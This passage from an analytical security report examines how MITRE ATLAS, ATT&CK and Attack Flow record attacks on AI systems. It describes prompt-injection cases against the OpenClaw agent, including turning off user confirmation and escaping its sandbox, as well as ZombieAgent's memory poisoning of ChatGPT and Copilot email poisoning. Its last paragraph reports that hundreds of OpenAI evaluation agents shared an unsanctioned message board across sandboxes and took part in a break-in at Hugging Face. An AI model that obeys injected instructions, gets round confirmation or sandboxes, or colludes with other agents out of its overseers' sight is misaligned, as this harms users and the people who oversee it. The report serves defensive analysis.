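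Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, made an early attempt to count which tactics recur. They describe their study as covering 89 attacks, but they coded the tactics of only 37: the 15 case studies then in ATLAS, 14 research papers and 8 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. How often each tactic appears in their codings depends on which of these sources the attacks came from.

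| Tactic | ATLAS (15 attacks) | AI Incident Database (8) | Research papers (14) | Total (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Attack Staging (now AI Attack Staging) | 12 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| Impact | 7 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Resource Development | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 |

Attack staging leads the count partly because all the papers are about constructing an attack. Resource Development appears in none of them, probably because academics don't write about that step, although they also need tools and data. In the incidents from the news, Impact is the most common of the three tactics, but the selection is odd there too. A keyword search for "attack" brought in a military drone that reportedly attacked soldiers in Libya, which is a possible attack by an AI system rather than on one.

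Tidjon and Khomh also found that one of the most frequent attack sequences runs from attack staging through Defense Evasion to Impact. All the examples they name come from research papers. They code the last two steps of these attacks as the same technique, evading the model, so the two tactics describe one action, and a defender can't break the chain between them.

A follow-up paper, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), covers 93 threats, of which 55 (59%) come from research papers, compared with 38% of the attacks coded in 2022. Any count of tactics from this collection will therefore again reflect research more than criminal activity.

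MITRE took a different approach after a series of reports about the OpenClaw agent. In its investigation, MITRE (2026) mapped four incidents to ATLAS techniques, combined them in one graph and looked for techniques that appeared repeatedly:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet. The researcher could read login details for connected services in the configuration file, and could use the chat to gain full control inside the agent's container, an isolated environment on the computer.
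- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated an add-on with hidden instructions that could run code on a user's computer. By exploiting flaws in the site that distributed it, they got its download count above 4,000 within an hour, which made the add-on look trustworthy.
- On 1 February, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link could take over the user's machine. The attack connected to OpenClaw's gateway, changed the agent's configuration to turn off user confirmation, and broke out of the isolated environment.
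- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make the agent run a script. The script planted lasting instructions through which an attacker could send new commands.

The recurring techniques were prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. In February 2026, though, MITRE had no mitigations to recommend against configuration changes, escapes from the isolated environment, or malicious links, and its report lists these as still under investigation.

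The method cannot establish that a technique is a chokepoint, because a technique can recur without being necessary. MITRE's account of the one-click attack includes no prompt injection, and the first researcher could read login details without instructing the agent. A perfect filter against prompt injection would have left both routes open. To find a chokepoint, an analyst has to remove a technique from the graph and check whether any route to the harm remains. This requires a graph that shows what each step made possible, as attack flows do.

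Four incidents from ten days, all found or demonstrated by researchers, are also limited evidence of what attackers will do. MITRE treats a technique's frequency and maturity label as a guide to its likelihood, but both depend on what researchers chose to examine. The investigation was more useful as a quick list of weaknesses in one product, OpenClaw. It led to seven new ATLAS techniques, and OpenClaw's developers could act on each finding whether or not the techniques were common elsewhere.

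### What a coverage chart shows

Many security teams keep a coverage chart, colouring the techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS that they can defend against or detect. Hutchins and colleagues published a forerunner in 2011, with the seven stages of the kill chain as rows and six military terms as columns: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Their example fills 22 of the 42 cells and leaves the "destroy" column empty. At the exploitation stage, for instance, monitoring software detects the attack, patching denies it and a memory protection feature disrupts it.

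Detection and prevention are worth keeping in separate columns, because a chart that uses a single colour for both doesn't show whether a defence can stop an attack or only reveal it. In 2011, intruders operated by hand after they got in, so an alarm gave the defender time to respond. The one-click attack on OpenClaw took milliseconds, so an alert that a person reads an hour later may help the investigation but can't stop the attack.

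A filled cell shows only that someone has matched a defence to a technique, not how many versions of the technique the defence stops, or how often. Researchers at Sundar's centre examined 144 rules for detecting attacks from Windows security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't reveal the depth or quality of detection. Using the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon as a test, they found that high coverage could hide gaps. To deal with this, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense now proposes scoring both the quality of detection and "implementation coverage", presumably the share of a technique's variants that the rules detect.

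One defence can also fill many cells. MITRE's OpenClaw report recommends guardrails, which filter what a model reads and writes, under five tactics: Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Exfiltration and Impact. A team that installs one such filter could colour cells in all five columns. If the five entries were independent and each blocked 30% of attempts, 17% of attacks would get through. If wording that gets past the filter once gets past it every time, 70% would get through. Naming the defence in each cell, instead of only colouring it, shows that the five entries rely on the same filter.

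Empty cells are also misleading because filling them isn't always the best use of money. Suppose an attack needs two stages, and the defences block the first 80% of the time but never block the second, so the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Blocking the second stage 10% of the time lowers this to 18%, while raising the block rate at the first from 80% to 90% lowers it to 10%. But if attackers can skip the first stage, extra protection there achieves nothing, and the money is better spent on the second. The chart doesn't show whether attackers can skip a stage.

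It is better to show gaps in test coverage than to leave them out. The documentation for Promptfoo, a tool for testing language-model applications, lists the ATLAS tactics that the tool can't directly test and labels them as coverage gaps. Dropping them would raise the percentage of tested tactics without making any application safer.

### Testing a whole path

A team can avoid many of these problems by imitating an attack from beginning to end, which is called emulation. MITRE's Caldera platform automates the behaviour of particular attackers, and MITRE worked with Microsoft on Arsenal, a tool for preparing machine learning systems to resist attacks.

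The Secure AI project, in which MITRE works with companies to develop ATLAS, has since built emulation playbooks. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the first scenarios cover prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The playbooks are written for Ansible, which automates the setup and running of computer systems, and let testers swap in different models. In May 2026 the project was still planning the Caldera plug-ins and the public release of the code. A playbook that stops once the chatbot accepts an instruction tests only one technique, so a team would have to extend it to the point of harm to test a whole attack.

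Testers could reproduce the Copilot attack from August 2024 stage by stage. They send a test account an email with false bank details, wait for the software to index it, ask Copilot the question an employee would ask, and check whether the answer contains the false details. They then run a test payment process to see whether a second person or a call to the supplier would catch the error. These payment checks may be the most reliable defence, but a chart of ATLAS techniques could easily omit them because they have nothing to do with AI.

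For each stage, the testers record how many runs reached it and how many got past. Suppose 60 of 100 emails reach the index, Copilot repeats the false details in 30 of those cases, and the payment check misses 6. The attack's success rate is 60/100 × 30/60 × 6/30 = 6%. Each rate is measured only on attacks that got past the previous stage, so the calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Multiplying pass rates from separate tests would give the right answer only if getting past one defence didn't change the chance of getting past the next.

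If an early defence stops nearly every attack, testers learn little about later defences. They can turn off the early defence in a test environment and continue, which shows what would happen if an attacker got past it. They should also let the people playing the attacker rehearse, change their wording and skip steps, since a fixed script tests only whether the defences stop that script.

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so one failed attack proves little. If n independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An attack that fails thirty times in a row could therefore still work one time in ten, which is enough for an attacker who can send hundreds of emails. A long series of failures is evidence only about the route the team tested.

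### Does using ATLAS improve security?

Direct evidence that ATLAS leads to better threat models or better detection is hard to find. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise, and suggests that ATLAS can help. This is the opinion of experienced practitioners, and they present no measurements to support it. Their recommendation is also cautious, placing ATLAS in the "Assess" category for things worth exploring.

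There is better evidence that people use ATLAS. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, combines ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves through the agent, its gateway, its messaging connections and its add-on marketplace. ATLAS describes what an attacker might do, but the diagrams are needed to find where a particular product allows it. The existence of this draft doesn't show whether ATLAS helped the draft's writers find threats they would otherwise have missed.

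Tests of individual mitigations are narrower in scope. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, proposes automated tests of how well one ATLAS mitigation works against prompt injection, which developers run while building a system. These tests can show that the mitigation works in a given product, but a team could have had the same idea without ATLAS.

A fair trial would give several teams the same description of an AI system but let only some of them use ATLAS. Assessors who didn't know which teams had used it would compare each team's list of threats with flaws that independent testers had found in the real system. They would also record each team's false leads and the time it spent, because a long catalogue can lead teams to list many threats that don't apply. To test detection, the trial could have each team build its defences and then measure how many complete attacks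 those defences stopped, including some attacks that ATLAS doesn't yet cover.

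## Recording a campaign of several attacks

Stage models usually describe one attacker carrying out one attack on one victim, but a campaign can include several attackers, attacks and victims. Attackers may break into hundreds of machines over many months, make money from some of them, use others to prepare a further attack, and compete with rivals who have found the same weakness. Recording such a campaign as a list of stages makes it easy to read and to compare with others, but leaves out much of what a defender needs to know.

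### What a list of stages loses

A list that names each tactic once does not show the order of the attacker's actions or how often each occurred. A numbered list of steps, such as an ATLAS case study, keeps the order and some of the repetition. It still leaves out some information, as several case studies in MITRE's July 2026 file show.

In one attack recorded by MITRE, researchers disguised network traffic to get it past a spyware detector. They repeatedly queried the detector and adjusted the traffic until it passed, but MITRE lists this whole loop as a single step. The record doesn't show how many queries the researchers needed, which matters to anyone setting a query limit.

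Like the AIKatz record, MITRE's record of the calendar attack on Google's assistant, Gemini, presents alternatives as a sequence. Its last 12 steps describe six possible outcomes, from unwanted content to stolen data. MITRE links these steps end to end, which wrongly suggests that the attacker had to delete a calendar event before taking control of the victim's boiler.

Recording an attack as a single line of steps also doesn't show which steps could be done in parallel. The researchers who rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 needed the code of a similar model, a training dataset and access to computing power. None of these depends on the others, but MITRE links each to the next. If each took a week, a reader would expect preparation to take three weeks, but a team working in parallel could finish in one. Defenders could therefore badly overestimate how long they have before an attack.

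The links can also misstate causes. MathGPT was an application that solved mathematics problems by running code written by a language model. A user got it to reveal the access key for its language model. According to the record, the user could have used the key to run up the owner's bill, and a further prompt then made the application hang. MITRE records the bill as leading to the hang, but the user never ran up the bill, and the hang only required the application to run whatever code the model wrote.

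Each case study has a single date, even if the attack took months. In one incident, an attacker published a harmless version of a tool that lets AI agents send email, waited for organisations to adopt it, and then released a version that secretly sent the attacker copies of their emails. The wait helped the attacker avoid the scrutiny that new tools receive. The steps in the case study don't include the length of the wait, which would help defenders decide how long to keep checking a tool they already trust.

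Finally, a list can merge the actions of different people. A group called Storm-2139 used stolen logins to access customers' accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and sold that access to others. Some buyers generated sexual images of celebrities. MITRE puts the sellers' and buyers' actions in one sequence, followed by the harm to the people in the images and then the cost to the account owners. Readers could infer from the links that the first harm led to the second, although the owners would have lost money whatever the images showed.

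### Criticism of linear kill chains

Complaints about linear models are almost as old as the intrusion kill chain. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) argued that the kill chain could harm network security by reinforcing an old habit of guarding the perimeter and keeping out malware. Microsoft's introduction to the model says critics commonly object that it works less well against insiders and attacks without malware. The criticism about malware also applies to attacks like the bank thief's.

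Other critics object to arranging the stages of an attack in a line. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber kill chain is outdated says Carbon Black*, Tom Kellermann, Carbon Black's chief cybersecurity officer, argues that attackers now work in cycles. Help Net Security's *Can XDR bring the kill chain back to its roots?* similarly argues that significant attacks don't follow a linear, malware-only progression. But it also says many people have forgotten that the model was meant to stop attacks early.

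Some of these critics worked for security companies, which have an interest in calling an older approach outdated, but the ATLAS records support their criticisms. Newer models partly address the complaint about malware by adding suitable stages, such as the injection of instructions into a language model. Adding stages doesn't help with loops, branches or several attackers, because the stages still form a single sequence.

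The usual reply is that kill chains were meant as aids to thought. Muller's *Cybersecurity in practice* (2024) draws on fieldwork in security organisations between 2018 and 2023. The head of a European computer emergency response team told Muller that the kill chain is "a way of thinking" and not just a model. On this view, a defender can use the stages to ask whether anyone has looked for a hidden remote connection, even if the attacker set one up out of the usual order or never set one up. Nassi and colleagues defend the promptware chain in much the same way.

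The reply is less reassuring given Muller's own argument that a method for thinking about threats also gives analysts ready-made categories and a suggested response to each. Events that look unpredictable one at a time can then appear to follow a constant pattern. Muller also finds that later models, including ATT&CK, keep the logic of matching attackers' behaviour to defensive measures.

The reply therefore works for planning meetings, where people can correct a simple model as they talk. It works less well for a database, because once an analyst has stored an attack as a line, other people and programs may treat the line as a finding about the attack.

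### ShadowRay on one line

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many computers, which together form a cluster. Its developer, Anyscale, expects users to keep clusters on a protected network, so the function for submitting jobs doesn't check who is using it. Many users left their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security, which named the weakness ShadowRay, reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of them. Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, so many security scanners didn't flag it.

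The ATLAS record (AML.CS0023) has seven steps. The last column of the table compares them with the evidence in Oligo Security's report.

| Step | Tactic | What the attackers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Reconnaissance | Scan the internet for exposed clusters | Inferred, since they found the clusters somehow |
| S01 | Initial Access | Run jobs on a cluster without permission | Observed |
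| S02 | Collection | Collect models and data | Possible, since both were within reach |
| S03 | Credential Access | Collect passwords and access tokens | Observed for scrambled passwords, possible for tokens |
| S04 | Exfiltration | Send the stolen material out | Possible for models and data, through remote connections the attackers had opened |
| S05 | Initial Access | Use stolen tokens to replace the victim's models with malicious ones | Possible |
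| S06 | Impact | Cause financial harm | Observed for cryptocurrency mining, possible for draining accounts |

MITRE describes all seven steps as things attackers "can" or "could" do, including the ones that happened. For four steps it adds what the researchers found, but those findings don't always support the step. For S02, the researchers saw companies' AI work running on the clusters, which means attackers could have reached the models but isn't evidence that anyone copied them. For S03, MITRE lists the keys and tokens found on the machines but leaves out the scrambled passwords, the one kind of login data that Oligo Security had evidence of attackers stealing.

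The original report is not always clear either about which data was only exposed and which was stolen. Oligo Security writes that the compromised servers leaked a great deal of sensitive information, but most of the details concern what attackers could have done with it. A reader has to go through the report sentence by sentence to tell the difference.

Initial Access occurs twice because the target changes. Up to S04, the attackers are after a company's computers and what is on them. At S05, they could use a stolen token to alter the company's models on Hugging Face and so reach anyone who downloads them. This would be a new attack, with the token theft as its support attack. Someone else might carry it out, since thieves can sell tokens. A list of tactics would show Initial Access only once, and the numbered list doesn't show where one attack ends and another could begin.

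### ShadowRay as a graph

The steps make more sense as a tree. Each one below needs the step it hangs from, but not the steps beside it.

```
Find an exposed cluster (inferred)
└─ Run jobs on it (observed)
   ├─ Mine cryptocurrency (observed)
   ├─ Steal scrambled passwords (observed)
   ├─ Open a remote connection (observed)
   ├─ Copy models and data (possible)
   └─ Take access tokens (possible)
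      ├─ Spend the victim's credit (possible)
      └─ Replace the victim's models (possible)
         └─ Reach people who download them (possible)
```

Recording the attacks as a tree instead of a line changes the estimated risk. On MITRE's line, mining belongs to the seventh step. If defences independently block 30% of attempts at each step, 0.7⁷, or 8%, of attempts succeed. In the tree, mining needs only three steps (finding a cluster, running a job on it and starting the miner), so 0.7³, or 34%, succeed. The line therefore understates the chance of successful mining by a factor of about four.

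Recording the campaign as a single line could also mislead a company about what to fix. Replacing every token would break MITRE's line before S05, so the company would appear safe from mining too, but the tree shows that mining would continue. Restricting who can run jobs on the cluster would cut off every branch, which makes running jobs a true chokepoint.

The tree still simplifies the campaign because it allows each step only one parent. Attackers could take tokens either by running a job or through a remote connection they had opened earlier, so the token step should have two parents, either of which is enough. A general graph allows several parents, but it must also show whether the attacker needs all of them or just one.

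Merging hundreds of clusters into one tree can also suggest attacks that never took place. Suppose attackers mined cryptocurrency on 80 clusters and stole passwords on 20 others. The merged tree would contain both branches, and a reader might conclude that a typical victim suffered both, although none did. Writing the number of clusters beside each branch would prevent this misreading. Those numbers aren't available here because Oligo Security reports that most of the compromised clusters it identified had miners or remote connections, but doesn't count the two separately.

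Dates are easier to add. The oldest remote connection the researchers found on a cluster dates from 5 September 2023, before the weakness was publicly disclosed. The first miner they noticed dates from 21 February 2024, more than five months later. The two finds may involve different clusters and different attackers, so the gap doesn't show how long anyone waited before mining. But the dates do show that some owners had months to notice something, which the numbered list leaves out.

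### What ATLAS's links allow

A step's "leads-to" field can name several later steps, so MITRE could enter the ShadowRay tree as it stands. A check of all 68 case studies in the July 2026 file (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067) found branches in only one. The steps in each of the other 67 follow a single line, though one of these has only one step.

This may reflect the history of the catalogue more than its editors' views. MITRE wrote many of the case studies as numbered lists, and software could have created the links by joining each item to the next. That would explain links that make no sense as causes, such as the one from an imaginary bill to a real crash. But it doesn't explain all of them. MITRE added the last five case studies in the file on 31 July 2026, and four are also single lines, including the calendar attack with its six alternative outcomes.

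The exception is ZombieAgent (AML.CS0066), a demonstration in which researchers at the security company Radware sent instructions to ChatGPT by email. The record has 12 steps. After ChatGPT follows the instructions (S04), it may save new instructions in its memory (S05) or go straight to using its connected tools (S06). The attack then splits into two branches, each with its own ending. One collects private data and sends it to the attacker, and the other collects email addresses and spreads the attack to other people.

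The graph is more useful to a defender than a numbered list because it makes clear that blocking the route by which data leaves would end the theft but not the spread. A list would suggest that stopping the theft also prevents everything after it.

But the links can't express whether a step requires all the steps that lead to it or only one of them. In the graph, two arrows lead to the use of tools, one directly from the injection and one from the poisoned memory. Either route should be enough, because the attacker can use the tools at once or come back to them in a later conversation. A program reading the file could just as well treat both routes as necessary, which would imply that protecting ChatGPT's memory would stop the whole attack.

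This record still links the preparation steps in a single sequence, in which the attacker writes the instructions, sets up a server for the stolen data, and then hides the instructions in an email. But hiding the instructions doesn't require a server, and neither does the branch that spreads the attack to other people.

MITRE could fix much of this without changing the format by reviewing the older case studies, deleting links that only reflect the step numbering, and adding the missing branches. Until then, automated analysis of the links will mostly show how MITRE numbered the steps.

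### Campaigns in ATT&CK

ATT&CK has a separate type of entry for campaigns. According to MITRE, the October 2026 version contains 61 campaign entries and 182 entries for groups of attackers. A campaign entry is useful when nobody knows who was responsible, or when a group has changed its methods over the years. A group's entry can combine techniques from unrelated intrusions, so a reader may imagine an attack that the group never carried out.

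MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), a campaign entry based on Oligo Security's report, covers the same events as the ATLAS case study. It gives the period (September 2023 to March 2024), names some of the affected sectors and lists ten techniques, but names no group. Only one technique, the exploitation of a system open to the internet, appears under the same name in both catalogues.

The ATT&CK entry keeps closer to what happened. It includes the mining, the attackers' efforts to avoid detection, and the password theft that ATLAS omits, and it leaves out the replacement of models. Each technique comes with a sentence about how the attackers used it. One of these sentences doesn't seem to fit its label, because it describes attackers running commands through remote connections, while the technique concerns changes to configuration files.

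The table lists the ten techniques without ordering or linking them, so a reader can't tell that password theft and mining were separate uses of the same access, or which techniques occurred together on the same cluster. It also omits the second attack that stolen tokens might have made possible. Leaving it out is right for a record of events, but a company that ran one of these clusters would want to know about the possible attack, because it might need to replace its tokens and check its models.

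The "last seen" date of March 2024 coincides with Oligo Security's report, which described the attacks as still active. The date therefore marks the end of the evidence, and the attacks may have continued after it.

A campaign entry and an ATLAS case study could complement each other. The campaign entry would record the dates, the victims and whatever is known about the attackers, and link to a separate graph for each attack. Analysts now have to combine the two by hand.

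### Attack Flow

Attack Flow, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is a language and a set of free tools for drawing attacks as graphs. The project's introduction opens with a 2015 remark by John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." This slogan may not describe every attacker; the ShadowRay miners, for example, may well have repeated one simple routine on every cluster they could find. Defenders can still benefit from a graph, because they have to consider what each attacker could do next.

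Cunningham and Robbins (2026), in *Attack Flow*, describe version 4, released in July 2026. A flow has three main parts:

- An action is something the attacker did, with a technique from a catalogue.
- A condition is a fact about the situation on which the next step depends, such as a cluster being open to the internet.
- An operator joins several paths and shows whether the attacker needs all of them ("and") or any one of them ("or").

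The Copilot case study has no step for the employee's question about bank details. Conditions would let the record include it, and an "and" operator can then show that the attack needs both the question and the malicious email in the index.

In the ShadowRay flow, an "or" would join the two ways of taking tokens. Replacing a victim's models would need an "and", because the attacker must have a token and the token must permit changes to models. A company could then see that giving its clusters read-only model tokens would stop attackers from replacing its models this way, even if they stole every token.

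Analysts can also attach tags to any part of a flow. Cunningham and Robbins suggest tags that record whether the defenders detected an action and whether they have fixed the weakness. Tags could also mark steps as observed, inferred or possible, which would have prevented most of the confusion in the ShadowRay record.

Version 4 supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK, so one flow can combine an ordinary break-in with an attack on a model. It also supports MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, a catalogue of fraudsters' methods. An analyst could therefore extend the bank thief's flow beyond the fraud detector to show what happens to the money.

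Graphing an attack takes more work than listing its steps. A list of 14 steps needs 14 labels, but a graph of the same attack could have a link between each of the 91 pairs of an earlier and a later step (14 × 13 / 2), and the analyst needs evidence for every link drawn. Incident reports often describe what attackers did without explaining what they needed in order to do it. People also disagree about links at least as much as about labels, judging by the 2026 review of coded incident reports.

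Graphs are also harder to compare than lists. Two analysts can count the tactics in their lists to see how far they agree. But if one draws the theft of passwords as a single action and the other divides it into three, their graphs will differ even though they agree on the facts. Graphs therefore need shared coding rules as much as lists do.

Version 4 can use an AI model to draft a flow from a report in seconds. This is sensible if someone checks the draft, and Cunningham and Robbins tell teams to compare it with the source and correct its assumptions. Oligo Security's report would be a good test because it describes at length what attackers could do with stolen access to OpenAI, Hugging Face, payment and messaging accounts. A draft that presented these possibilities as events would add several attacks for which there is no evidence. MITRE's own ATLAS record already includes one of them,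 so human checking doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

A riskier feature is the Technique Inference Engine, a machine learning model trained on threat reports and detection data. It suggests techniques that tend to occur together with those already in the flow, and an analyst can add a suggestion directly as a connected action. But a technique common in similar attacks may not have occurred in this one. If each suggestion had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, and an analyst accepted ten without checking, three would be wrong on average, and the chance of all ten being right would be under 3%.

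The engine's suggestions are more useful as a list of places to look. If it lists password theft as a probable step, an investigator can search the logs for evidence and add the step only if they find some. Until then, the investigator should tag the step "possible" or leave it out of the flow. Otherwise, a step that never happened may end up in a published report, and later in the data used to train the next version of the engine.

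Cunningham and Robbins describe the engine's suggestions as related ATT&CK techniques, so it may not help much with steps that exist only in ATLAS, such as training a copy of the target model. An analyst who relies on it could end up with a detailed record of the network intrusion but little about the attack on the model.

The drafting feature requires a team to supply its own key for an AI service. Some organisations won't want to send reports about a recent break-in to an outside company, because the reports may contain confidential details. They can instead run a separate version on their own systems, which gives them more control but also more to maintain.

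The table compares the four kinds of record as people currently use them.

| | List of tactics | ATLAS case study | ATT&CK campaign | Attack Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repetition | No | Partly, since one step may contain a loop | No | Yes, if the analyst draws it |
| Branches and parallel work | No | Allowed, but one case in 68 has branches | No | Yes |
| What each step needs | No | Unreliable | No | Yes, with conditions and operators |
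| Time | No | One date | Dates first and last seen | A timeline, if the analyst has the times |
| Attackers and victims | No | One field for the actor and one for the target | Affected sectors, and a group if known | Only if the analyst adds them |

Neither Cunningham and Robbins nor the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports a test of whether teams make better decisions with flows than with lists. For a short attack with one route, such as a single prompt injection that produces a false answer, a numbered list is probably enough. A graph is worth the effort when an attack has several possible outcomes, when one attack could start another, or when a team must choose which step to block.

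### Several attackers

Even a good graph doesn't show how many attackers there were. Oligo Security's 2024 report refers to several mining campaigns but suggests that the attackers probably belonged to one established group, because the compromised clusters shared features. Shared features are weak evidence of a single attacker when the tools are available to anyone.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) found new attackers using the same weakness in November 2025. By then, more than 200,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, up from a few thousand. The attacks came in two waves. The first used files hosted on the code-sharing site GitLab, which removed them on 5 November. By 10 November, the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when the copy there went offline on 17 November, they replaced it the same day.

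It isn't obvious whether the new operation belongs in the same campaign record as the one reported in 2024. The weakness, the kind of victim and the main purpose are the same, but the attackers are different. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the new operation may have begun in September 2024, only six months after the earlier report. Two linked records seem best, since a single one would suggest that one group had kept going for more than two years. The new operation's two waves belong in one record, because the same attackers were responding to the loss of their files.

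Rival groups also fought over the same clusters, shutting down one another's miners and trying to keep competitors out. Pitropakis and colleagues included colluding attackers in their 2019 taxonomy, but recording competition requires a different kind of link, one that shows when one attacker's action ended another's attack. Without it, an investigator who sees a miner stop might credit the victim's defences. A defender who removes one group's software may also only make room for another group.

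It is therefore safer to record the attacker for each action than once for the whole campaign, and to allow "unknown" as an answer. The same applies to victims. In the ShadowRay case, the victims would include the companies that owned the clusters and, if anyone had replaced the models, the people who downloaded the replacements.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is even harder to record as the work of a single attacker. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 of OpenAI's evaluation agents that shared an unsanctioned message board while running in separate sandboxes. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the independent evaluator METR found that 700 of them took part in the attack. Naming OpenAI as the attacker would wrongly suggest that the company ordered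 the break-in, while treating the agents as one attacker would hide how they worked together. The record therefore needs separate entries for the agents, their number and the organisation that ran them.
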